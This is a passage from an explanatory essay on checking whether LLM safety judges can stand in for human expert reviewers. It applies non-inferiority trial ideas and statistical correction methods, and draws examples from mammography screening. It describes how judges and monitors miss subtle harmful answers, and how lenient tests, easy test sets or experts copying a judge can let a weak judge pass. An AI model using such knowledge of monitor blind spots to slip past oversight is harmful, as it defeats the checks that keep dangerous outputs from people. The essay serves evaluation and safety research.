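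A judge can have high agreement with the chemists and still miss a small number of serious failures. In the earlier example, three of the 20 answers that all three chemists call harmful could be severe. The judge could miss those three, get every other unanimous answer right, and still match the majority on the 24 disputed ones. Replacing a chemist with this judge would raise agreement from 0.625 to about 0.69, because agreement rises more on the disputed answers than it falls on the severe ones. With 300 answers in the same proportions, the judge would comfortably pass the AltRA-Test while missing every severe failure.

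Other models may share such misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes ten responses that human annotators labelled harmful but that a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much stronger, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. But among responses that the first judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones. The human labels are somewhat uncertain, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses in the full sample. Still, the result suggests that a stronger model may also miss harmful responses that a weaker one confidently passes.

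Mistakes that the model shares with the human panel are harder to find, because they look like agreement. If three chemists and the model all pass an unfamiliar but workable recipe, the model ties with every chemist, but if it alone flags the danger, it loses to all three. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based only on human labels can detect shared errors. They simulated people and a model that chose the same wrong label about half the time when they erred. The AltRA-Test still accepted only 2% of the models that were less accurate than the people. This is reassuring about models that make more errors overall, but not about one that makes few errors and shares the panel's most dangerous ones. When only the people had the bias, the test accepted 91% of the more accurate models instead of nearly all, because their correct labels differed from the people's mistaken ones.

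Calderon and colleagues suggest several changes for cases where a simple majority is a poor guide. Researchers can give more weight to better-qualified annotators, or to items that a single annotator flags. The second option suits safety work, where one chemist may notice what two others missed. If only one expert is available, researchers can test whether the model matches the expert better than less qualified people do. A model that passes this test may predict the expert's labels better than a student does and still be much worse than the expert. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, when agreement is low, to use a smaller ε and more items.

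When correct answers are available, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing both the model and the people with those answers and setting ε to zero. The test then shows whether the model outperforms the people. A safety team can do this only if someone has established, independently of the panel, how dangerous each answer is.

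## Whether the comparison could have exposed a worse protocol

Even when a developer knows which answers are harmful, a comparison may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to detect when a judge misses more of them than the experts do. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that this is hard to notice because a successful non-inferiority trial, unlike a trial that finds a difference, usually contains no proof that it could have detected one.

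Mistakes that blur the difference between treatments favour a finding of non-inferiority, so investigators have less incentive to prevent them than in a trial meant to show that a treatment is better. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Axelsson (2025) adds in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that investigators may even gain from not fully carrying out their own protocol.

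*Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002) reports on 340 patients who received the herb, the established antidepressant sertraline or a placebo. After eight weeks, 23.9% of the herb group and 24.8% of the sertraline group had fully responded, but so had 31.9% of the placebo group. The similar rates for the herb and sertraline therefore don't show that the herb works. Sertraline beat the placebo on one secondary measure but on neither of the two main ones, and the researchers acknowledged that the trial may have had low assay sensitivity, meaning a limited ability to distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones.

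### Easy cases, missing failures and tired reviewers

In places where malaria is common, adults often recover without treatment, so even an ineffective medicine can seem to work well. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how the choice of patients can hide a difference between treatments. Blatantly harmful answers can hide a difference in an AI evaluation in the same way. Suppose a test set has 420 harmful answers, of which 400 are blatant and 20 subtle. (These figures, and those in later examples that name no source, are invented.) The experts and the judge both catch all the blatant ones. The experts also catch 18 of the subtle ones, and the judge catches ten of those 18. The judge's overall loss is 1.9 points, with an upper limit below 4, so it passes a five-point margin even though it is 40 points worse on the subtle answers.

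Easy test sets appear to be common. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers rarely evaluate safety judges beyond their agreement with people on simple, static benchmarks. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If a comparison used only violent answers, evaluators could approve a judge for financial advice even though it assesses that advice poorly.

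A test set with very few failures can make a poor judge look good. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a model judge's safety-risk labels matched the human labels on 72.2% of 54 outputs. Giving every output the most common label would have matched 79.6%, and the judge matched none of the 11 human labels that indicated a risk. The pilot is weak evidence about judges in general, because one person wrote both the test items and the labels, and the judge graded some of its own outputs. But it shows why a judge's agreement rate should be compared with the rate from always giving the most common label.

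Tired reviewers lower the standard the judge has to meet. Suppose fresh experts catch 90% of harmful answers, the judge catches 80%, and their misses are unrelated. With 420 harmful answers and a five-point margin, the judge has almost no chance of passing. If the experts are tired and also catch only 80%, its chance rises to about 44%. With tired experts and 1,000 harmful answers, the chance is about 80%, so a larger study makes the judge more likely to wrongly pass.

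Carelessness can also hurt the candidate. The FDA points out that some errors add random variation, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. That happens here too, as the experts disagree with the judge on 32% of the harmful answers when tired, compared with 26% when fresh. Without this extra variation, the judge would pass even more often.

Vague instructions have a similar effect because reviewers interpret them differently, which makes their labels noisy. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that noisy human labels largely explain why model judges seem to match people. On items where people agreed almost perfectly, they matched each other much better than the models matched them. When the noise is extreme, even a judge that labels at random can pass, as in the AltRA-Test simulations. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a useful check,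 which is to run a control with only human raters. GPT-4-turbo seemed to outdo human raters on code summaries that the raters disagreed about, but the control reproduced this advantage, so it could come from how researchers select and pool the ratings rather than from any special skill in the model.

### When the experts have seen the model's answer

If experts see the judge's label before deciding, or consult a model themselves, the study records some model review as expert review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. The researchers took the majority label of five workers as correct and scored GPT-4's labels against it. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against workers who had labelled the quotes unaided, and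 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but most groups felt they understood the task better. They did not fail significantly more of the comprehension questions the researchers had mixed in, so a routine attention check would not have revealed the suggestions' influence. Suggestions can also make a panel look more reliable, because people who follow the same suggestion agree with each other.

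Expertise may not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a model (Cohen's kappa) was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Neither study involved safety review, and both used tasks with room for interpretation. A chemist may be harder to sway about whether a synthesis works, though probably not about a borderline case.

Drug trials have a comparable problem called crossover, in which patients in one group end up taking the other group's treatment. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated trials with 505 patients in each group and a margin of ten percentage points. The new treatment was exactly ten points worse, so it should have passed only 2.5% of the time. If 10% of each group switched, the measured difference would shrink from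 ten points to eight, and Mo and colleagues report that the rate of false passes can rise to 8–10%. These results apply when investigators compare the groups as originally assigned, the standard analysis.

The same mechanism operates when experts copy a judge, but the figure of 8–10% does not apply. Copying makes the judge's shortfall look smaller and also removes disagreements, which narrows the interval. Suppose the experts and the judge both grade 420 harmful answers and disagree on 10% of them, and the judge is exactly five points worse, which is also the allowed margin. If the experts adopt the judge's label on a random tenth of the answers, the chance of a false pass rises from 2.5% to about 5%. The increase is smaller than in the drug trial partly because only the experts' labels change, while patients switched in both directions. The chance is about 22% if the experts copy 30% of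 the labels, and about 64% if they copy half.

Experts are unlikely to copy at random, though. In this example, they do better than the judge because they alone catch about 32 answers, while the judge alone catches about ten. Experts are most likely to defer to the judge when they are unsure. If they deferred on those 32 answers, less than 8% of the total, the judge would appear better than the experts.

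Contamination can also make the judge look worse by comparison, because experts who accept its warnings but ignore its reassurances will catch more than they would alone. Unlike a patient who switches drugs, an expert may be only partly influenced, and there may be no record of it. So although the drug simulation shows that a little contamination can matter, a safety team can't use it to predict how large the effect will be.

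### Testing the tests on newborn seizures

Even with sound labels, the wrong statistical test can approve a poor grader. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in software that detects seizures in newborns. These seizures often have no visible signs, so specialists look for them in electrical recordings of the brain. The specialists sometimes disagree, and no objective record shows who is right. Several teams have claimed that their software matches experts, but they used different tests.

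Kljajic and colleagues simulated raters of known quality to find out which tests work. They generated a sequence of seizure probabilities for a recording, then created raters who marked each moment as seizure or not. The simulated experts followed the probabilities closely. The other raters marked too many seizures, marked too few, or made errors in no consistent direction.

The researchers made 116 datasets, each with 30 raters, of whom between 1 and 29 were experts. In half the datasets, seizure and non-seizure moments were equally common, and in the other half non-seizure moments were 25 times as common as seizure moments. Each test treated every rater in turn as the software and compared that rater with the other 29. A good test would pass every expert and fail everyone else. The score is the share of correct verdicts, with more weight on datasets that had more experts. A test that passed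 everyone would score 0.656.

| To pass, the software must... | Score across the four groups of datasets |
|---|---|
| Keep the panel's agreement close to its original level, on average, when it replaces each rater in turn | 0.964 to 0.993 |
| Do so for a majority of the raters it replaces | 0.849 to 0.926 |
| Agree with the majority label about as well as the raters agree with each other | 0.842 to 0.884 |
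| Keep agreement close to its original level for every rater it replaces | 0.731 to 0.817 |
| Differ from individual raters by no more than the raters differ among themselves | 0.658 to 0.690 |
| Keep agreement close to its original level for at least one rater it replaces | 0.658 to 0.662 |

The last two tests were barely better than passing everyone. Replacing one rater successfully is easy if the panel includes a poor one. The test based on differences between individual raters takes its margin from the widest gaps among them, so a few poor raters can make it very lenient. Requiring success against every rater excluded all the poor raters but also rejected many experts. The majority rule, which resembles the alt-test's pass mark, was stricter than the last two tests but more lenient than requiring success against every rater.

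The best test used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels, to measure agreement. With another measure, Gwet's AC1, the test did just as well on balanced data but scored only 0.848 and 0.802 when seizures were rare. In a separate simulation with rare seizures, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when a rater identified none of the seizure moments correctly. A safety team looking for rare failures could have the same problem if it chose an agreement measure that hardly responds to misses.

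Kljajic and colleagues then tried the tests on a real detector, published in 2019, using recordings from 79 newborns that three experts had marked. An earlier validation study had reported the detector as non-inferior under a different criterion. The detector failed the average-agreement test because the lower limit for the change in kappa was −0.176, well below the margin of −0.077. It also failed the three other tests based on replacing raters, including the most lenient, but it passed the test against the majority label despite missing 27% of the seizure moments. A developer who chose a test after seeing the data could therefore have reported either a pass or a failure.

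The simulations left out some features of real review. They treated each moment as independent, although real seizures last for some time. The poor raters were deliberately inaccurate, not just less experienced. Panels of 30 are also much larger than the usual three. One of the researchers, Robert Hogan, had introduced the original version of the winning test. Even that test could pass poor raters when the panel contained few experts.

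Another weakness of the winning test is that its margin comes from the statistical uncertainty in the panel's own agreement, so a smaller study gets a wider margin. A safety team would do better to base its margin on the harm from missed failures, as described earlier. The team can still borrow the method of trying a test on good and bad graders before relying on its results.

### Adding a protocol that ought to fail

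A developer can build this check into the comparison. Drug investigators do this with a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some the established one and some a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, that result shows the trial can detect a difference. The EMA considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without a treatment known to work.

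In an AI evaluation, a deliberately weakened protocol can replace the placebo. The developer uses it to grade the same answers that the experts and the judge grade, and analyses its results in the same way. If the weakened protocol also passes as non-inferior to the experts, the judge's pass is little evidence that the judge is no worse than they are. This check would expose a problem caused by an easy test set, a tired panel or a lenient statistical test, even if the developer had not suspected it.

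The third arm would also make informal comparisons easier to interpret. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.71 between a model judge and human annotators on 90 responses, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. It concludes that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. If a judge known to be much worse also scored about 0.7 on those responses, the comparison would be too insensitive to support that conclusion.

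The third arm should be only somewhat worse than the developer can accept. A keyword filter might miss most harmful answers, so finding that it is worse than the experts shows only that the study can detect a huge loss. With a five-point margin, an arm that is ten points worse than the experts is more informative. If that arm disagrees with the experts on 14% of 420 harmful answers, the study has about an 81% chance of showing that its loss exceeds the margin.

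The weakness also has to be realistic. The developer could use an older model, or remove the part of the judge's instructions that describes subtle hazards. Deleting a random tenth of a good judge's warnings would not work, because the deletions would affect blatant answers as often as subtle ones. The third arm would then fail even on a test set too easy to expose a judge with a realistic weakness. The EMA expects investigators to specify in advance how they will assess assay sensitivity, and a developer could likewise specify the result the third arm must produce.

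Usually this is cheap. At five cents an answer, a weakened model judge can grade 420 stored answers for $21, and nobody is harmed by its mistakes. But there are cases where a third arm is impractical:

- The weakened protocol needs people. Chemists who spend half the usual time on each answer would still cost about $10,500 for 420 answers.
- Each protocol produces its own behaviour to grade. A third arm in the laboratory trial of novices would have needed dozens more participants, and a deliberately weak red team could take weeks to run.
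- The protocol intervenes in a live system. A weak monitor can run silently beside a good one, but it can't take over the decision to stop a dangerous action without putting people at risk.

A developer without a third arm has to rely on earlier studies. The FDA asks for evidence that similar trials regularly distinguished good treatments from poor ones, and that the new trial was conducted as well as those were. If experts caught about 90% of comparable planted failures in earlier studies but only 75% in this one, something has probably gone wrong. A team running its first comparison has no earlier studies to rely on, so it needs the third arm more.

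### Graded failures, blinding and a record of misses

A developer might plant blatant, moderate and subtle versions of the same hazard and report sensitivity at each level. This would show whether the test set is too easy and at what difficulty the judge begins to fail. The most informative level is one where the experts usually catch the hazard and the weakened protocol often misses it. Cases that every grader catches, or that none catches, are too easy or too hard to show a difference.

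*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with small, controlled changes, some to the quality being judged and others only to the style. Human annotators established which way a verdict should move, and separate families of models wrote, checked and judged the material. Both kinds of change are necessary, because a judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would react to every planted hazard and still be useless. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates such checks and specifies for each change whether the verdict should stay the same or move in a particular direction. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses an even simpler control, giving a judge two identical answers to see whether it prefers one. None of these checks covers a hazard that the developer has not thought of.

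The experts also need to beat a trivial baseline, such as the keyword filter, on the study's cases. This check would expose a panel too tired, too poorly instructed or not expert enough to serve as a reference. In the depression trial, sertraline failed the equivalent check against placebo on the main measures. When established drugs do not reliably beat a placebo, the FDA regards only a superiority result as interpretable. By the same reasoning, a developer whose experts do not reliably beat a filter should have to show that the judge catches more known failures than the experts.

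Blinding prevents the experts from copying labels that the study would otherwise show them. The safety study *SARSteer* (2025) had people label 500 responses from audio models without knowing which model had produced each one, whether a defence was active or what the model judge had decided. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 responses they called unsafe and 43 of the 314 they called safe. Because the annotators hadn't seen the judge's labels, copying can't explain the close match on unsafe responses, though easy cases still could. Anyone who settles disagreements should be blinded too, and the experts should not know which answers are planted.

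Blinding does not stop an expert from privately consulting a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an earlier estimate that as many as 40% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for a summarising task. They propose a statistical check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The developer has a model label the same items, then compares people's answers only on items to which the model gave the same label, such as "harmless". Among those items, two people who did the work themselves should agree more often on the same item than on two different ones. Someone who copied the model will not show this extra agreement. In simulations, the method was good at detecting people who copied a model or answered at random. It may not catch someone who does the work and then selectively combines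 their own answer with the model's. A supervised room without access to other models is a more direct safeguard for a small panel of chemists.

The developer can publish a record of which planted failures the experts missed. Outsiders could then check whether the experts performed as well as usual and whether the judge missed the same answers. The wording of a subtle recipe may be dangerous to publish, so the developer could publish only counts by severity and difficulty and show the answers only to auditors.

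The experts' known error rates also help with other answers, where their labels are the only standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The experts catch 80 and wrongly flag 18 harmless ones, while the judge catches 80 and raises no false alarms. If the experts' misses are unrelated to the judge's, the judge will flag 64 of the 98 answers that the experts flagged. Its sensitivity will appear to be 65%, although it is really 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the true figure from the experts' known rates of misses and false alarms. The calculation assumes that the judge is no more likely to miss a harmful answer if the experts missed it, and no more likely to flag a harmless answer if the experts flagged it. If the experts copied the judge, this assumption fails and the corrected figure will also be wrong.

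## Protocols that keep some human review

A developer who can't show that a model judge matches the experts can still save money by using the experts for only part of the work. In a sampling hybrid, the judge grades every output, experts also label a random subset, and the developer uses the experts' labels to correct the failure rate estimated from the judge's grades. This can give a sound estimate even if the judge is poor. In a triage hybrid, experts review only the outputs that the judge selects, so the evaluation misses every failure that the judge clears.

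### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags 4% of a system's outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. (These figures, and those in later examples that name no source, are invented.) The 4% consists of 80% of the real failures plus 2% of the harmless outputs. Solving for the share of real failures gives the misclassification correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

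Here that is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. Among 10,000 outputs there would be about 256 failures, of which the judge catches 205 and misses 51. The other 195 of its 400 flags are false alarms.

Because most outputs are harmless, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. The corrected rate is 1.3% if the specificity is 97% and 3.8% if it is 99%. Raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the corrected rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. If experts check 200 harmless outputs and find four false alarms, the specificity could be anywhere from about 95% to 99.5%, and the corrected rate could be from below zero to above 4%.

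Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a limit α. They first work out what share of outputs the judge would flag if the system were exactly at the limit:

α′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α.

For a 5% limit and the judge above, α′ is 5.9%. Feng and colleagues then lower this threshold to allow for chance variation in the judge's large sample and in the small human-labelled sample used to estimate the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged outputs and 515 labelled ones, 15 of which are failures, the system passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.5% of outputs. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 5.5%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap".

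They also derive the condition under which adding the judge beats using the human labels alone. If *R* is the true failure rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the condition for large samples is

(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² × *R*(1 − *R*) > α² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*R* + (1 − α)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *R*).

The judge in the example fails this condition, because the left side is about 0.015 and the right side is about 0.034. The developer would do better to ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts and test the system on the expert labels. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would meet the condition. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, Feng and colleagues likewise found that the method clearly beat human labels alone only when the judge was good. They warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

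The simple correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every kind of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that can allow error rates to vary by kind of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. Score each label 1 for a failure and 0 for a harmless output. The judge grades *N* outputs, and both the judge and the experts grade a further *n* outputs chosen at random. In the form given by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, the estimate is

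(average judge label over the *N* outputs) + (average of expert label minus judge label over the *n* outputs).

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 10,000 outputs. On another 500 outputs, the judge flags 20 and the experts flag 13, so the experts' rate is 1.4 percentage points lower. Subtracting that difference from 4% gives an estimate of 2.6%.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, even if it labels outputs at random. A judge that flags too many outputs does so equally, on average, in both random samples, so the second term subtracts the amount by which the first overstates the failure rate. The correction does require the subset to be chosen at random. It also moves the estimate towards the experts' labels, so the failure rate leaves out any hazard that the experts routinely miss.

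What a bad judge does affect is the precision. The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge label)/*N* + Var(expert label − judge label)/*n*.

The first part shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, but the second shrinks only when experts label more outputs or the judge agrees with them more often. If the judge in the example caught ten of the 13 failures and raised ten false alarms, the 95% interval would be about ±1.5 points. The 500 expert labels alone would give ±1.4, so using the judge would make the estimate slightly less precise.

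A tuning parameter λ fixes this by giving the judge's labels less weight. At λ = 1 the estimate is the one above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the experts' labels. The best value here is about 0.47, which narrows the interval to ±1.1 points. Experts working alone would need about 770 labels to match that. At the earlier prices, the hybrid costs about $25,500, compared with $38,500 for the 770 expert labels.

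The effective number of human labels typically seems to grow by about half. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, gained about 50% when they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers this way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a similar rule of thumb, that a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.4 between the judge's labels and the human ones makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels. For yes-or-no labels, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.37 and a kappa of 0.59. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their own test, but they value their test for showing what kinds of errors a judge makes.

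### How many expert labels a judge can save

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns this reasoning into a formula for planning a study. The developer chooses the probability that each output goes to an expert, so the weights in the analysis are correct by design, even if the judge predicts the experts badly. Let *n*\* be the number of expert labels the study would need without a judge, and let *N* now be the total number of outputs, all of which the judge grades. The number of expert labels that gives the same precision, *n*, satisfies

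1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) × [1 + (1 − ρ²) × (*N* − *n*)/*n*].

If a study needs 200 expert labels and ρ² is 0.7, grading 400 outputs with the judge reduces the requirement to about 92, and grading 2,000 reduces it to 65. Grading more outputs than that barely helps, because *n* can never fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the judge with a ρ² of 0.37, the minimum is 126. The developer needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few expert labels.

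Dorner and colleagues prove that this floor holds under the same random sampling for any unbiased estimator that uses only the two sets of pass-or-fail labels. No such estimator can multiply the effective number of expert labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). Let *b* be the share of outputs that deserve a pass, and *A* the share on which the judge agrees with the truth. The paper also shows that if 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

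Dorner and colleagues were considering a new model that is better at a task than its judge. In safety work, *b* is the share of safe outputs, so the condition is that the judge makes at least as many errors as the system has failures. When failures are rare, even a very good judge meets this condition. If a system fails once in 1,000 outputs, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with the truth 99.9% of the time or less. A judge that makes half as many errors as there are failures could raise the multiplier to at most four, and a tenfold saving would require at most one error for every five failures.

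In the experiments with academic questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible multiplier stayed below two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses. *The RAT* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, describes a judge that fell well short of even this limit. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often approved results that people had marked as failures, and adding its labels to 200 human-annotated samples barely reduced the uncertainty.

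The limit assumes that experts label outputs at a uniform rate. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 400 of 10,000 outputs, and about half of those flags were correct. If the experts label 110 of the flagged outputs and 390 of the 9,600 cleared ones, and the developer weights the results to correct for the different rates, the interval narrows to about ±0.8 points. Matching that with randomly chosen labels would take roughly three times as many. The interval is only approximate, because the 390 cleared outputs would contain about two failures. The gain is smaller if the developer instead varies the rate by topic, according to how well the judge predicts the experts on each. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* reports a saving of at most 12.9% from this approach in its examples.

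Correcting the failure rate doesn't show which outputs are failures. The developer in the example learns that about 256 of the 10,000 outputs are failures, but can't tell which of the 9,600 outputs the judge cleared are the 51 failures it missed. Nobody will find or fix those, except the few in the experts' sample. A sampling hybrid can therefore support a claim that it estimates the failure rate as well as the experts do, but not that it catches as many failures.

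### When the judge decides what people see

In triage, experts read only the outputs that the judge flags as likely to be harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 2,000 outputs, including 90 of the harmful ones. If the experts catch 90% of the harmful outputs they read, triage catches 81, while experts who read everything would catch 90. Triage reduces the experts' reading by 80%, but it also lowers sensitivity by nine percentage points, which is more than a five-point margin allows.

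The hybrid's sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge refers to the experts, multiplied by the share of those that the experts catch. It can't exceed the share that the judge refers, however good the experts are. The loss in sensitivity compared with full expert review will be smaller if the experts would also have missed the failures that the judge cleared, or if they read more carefully when they have fewer outputs to read.

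The common-sense rule of referring only the judge's low-confidence verdicts to an expert misses its high-confidence errors. This rule would not have referred any of the ten harmful responses in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, which a safety judge had passed with high confidence.

To find out what the judge missed, the experts have to audit a random sample of the 8,000 outputs it cleared, ideally mixed in with the referred ones so that they don't know which outputs were cleared. In the example, an audit of 500 has about a 52% chance of finding none of the ten harmful outputs. Even if it finds none, there could still be as many as about 46 harmful outputs among the 8,000, in which case the judge would have referred only two-thirds of the failures.

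To rule out five or more harmful outputs among those the judge cleared, reviewers would have to audit about 3,600 cleared outputs and find none harmful, which would reduce the saving in reading from 80% to 44%. A developer can reduce the reading in each round by pooling audits across rounds. Over ten rounds of the same size, auditing about 470 cleared outputs per round and finding none harmful would rule out an average of five or more missed failures per round, provided that neither the judge nor the system changes in the meantime.

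The developer can audit a larger share of the outputs that the judge nearly referred for human review, as long as every cleared output has some chance of selection and the developer weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Triage in breast screening

Medicine has tested triage most thoroughly in breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A 2019 feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, calculated the effect of not showing radiologists the images that an AI system scored as low-risk. It used 2,652 existing examinations, 653 of them with cancer. One threshold cut the reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers from review, and a more cautious one cut it by 17% and excluded 1%. The radiologists' average score for telling cancers from normal images stayed within a non-inferiority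 margin of 0.05 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the workflow passed on that measure even when 7% of the cancers were excluded.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious form of triage. The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest, so every mammogram still had at least one human reader. The radiologists saw the scores and, after a first look, could display marks over suspicious areas.

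The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. These counts leave out the cancers that screening missed, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The margin was 20%, so the rate in the AI group could be at most 1.2 times that in the control group. Hernström and colleagues report that this margin required 100,000 participants.

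Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

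The trial passed narrowly. Judging by the width of that interval, it would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing if the two kinds of screening had been equally good. It passed because the AI group did better. The margin was also looser than it looks, because many interval cancers are not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 31% showed signs of cancer that someone might have missed. If the Swedish share is similar, a 20% rise in interval cancers could mean that readers missed about 64% more visible cancers.

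The higher sensitivity makes such a rise unlikely, though it may make the AI group's result look better than it was. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next round, or ever. The number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which suggests screening wasn't simply finding more harmless disease. But among invasive cancers, most of the increase was in the lowest grade (100 with AI and 67 without).

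Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Even so, MASAI is strong evidence that this form of triage can cut reading by nearly half without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers. In a safety evaluation, the counterpart would be a judge that decides whether one chemist or two read each answer. MASAI is not evidence that any answers can go unread.

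Another trial did test leaving low-risk mammograms unread. It applied both procedures to the same 31,301 women, so two radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI system cleared. According to the abstract on cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, the AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure. The rise in detection is a net figure, so the AI system may still have cleared some cancers that the standard readers found. The double reading audited every cleared case, but it couldn't reveal cancers that both procedures missed.

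### Whether AI evaluation has an equivalent outcome

The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because a cancer that screening misses often causes symptoms within a couple of years. A biopsy then settles the diagnosis, and a cancer registry records it under the woman's name. The researchers could link that record to her screening group, and the outcome didn't depend on either set of readers' judgment. These interval cancers were also common enough to count, with about 175 among the 106,000 women.

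A harmful answer that a judge clears usually leaves no such record. Most of these answers may cause no harm, and someone who uses one to make a weapon will try to hide it. No registry connects injuries with the answers that contributed to them. The worst harms are also too rare to compare. If one answer in a million led to an injury, it would take about 175 million answers to produce as many injuries as MASAI had interval cancers. The developer would also probably have replaced the model by the end of a two-year follow-up.

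Faults in AI-written code often show up when the code is used, so a developer could randomly assign code changes to full review or to triage, then count the defects and reversals over the next six months. This would work for bugs that make a program crash, but not for a backdoor that nobody notices. To measure hidden failures, the developer has to either plant known failures before the triage step or have independent experts later examine a random sample from both groups.

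## Whether the result holds for later models and changed judges

A validation study compares grades from one version of a judge with grades from one group of experts, on the outputs of particular systems. The developer then relies on the result for models that did not exist when the study ran. This assumes constancy, meaning that the protocol performs now as it did in the study. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) describes how constancy can fail in drug trials through placebo creep, in which a drug's advantage over a placebo shrinks over time. AI judges carry a further risk because a provider can replace the underlying model at any time, while a drug remains the same molecule after its trial.

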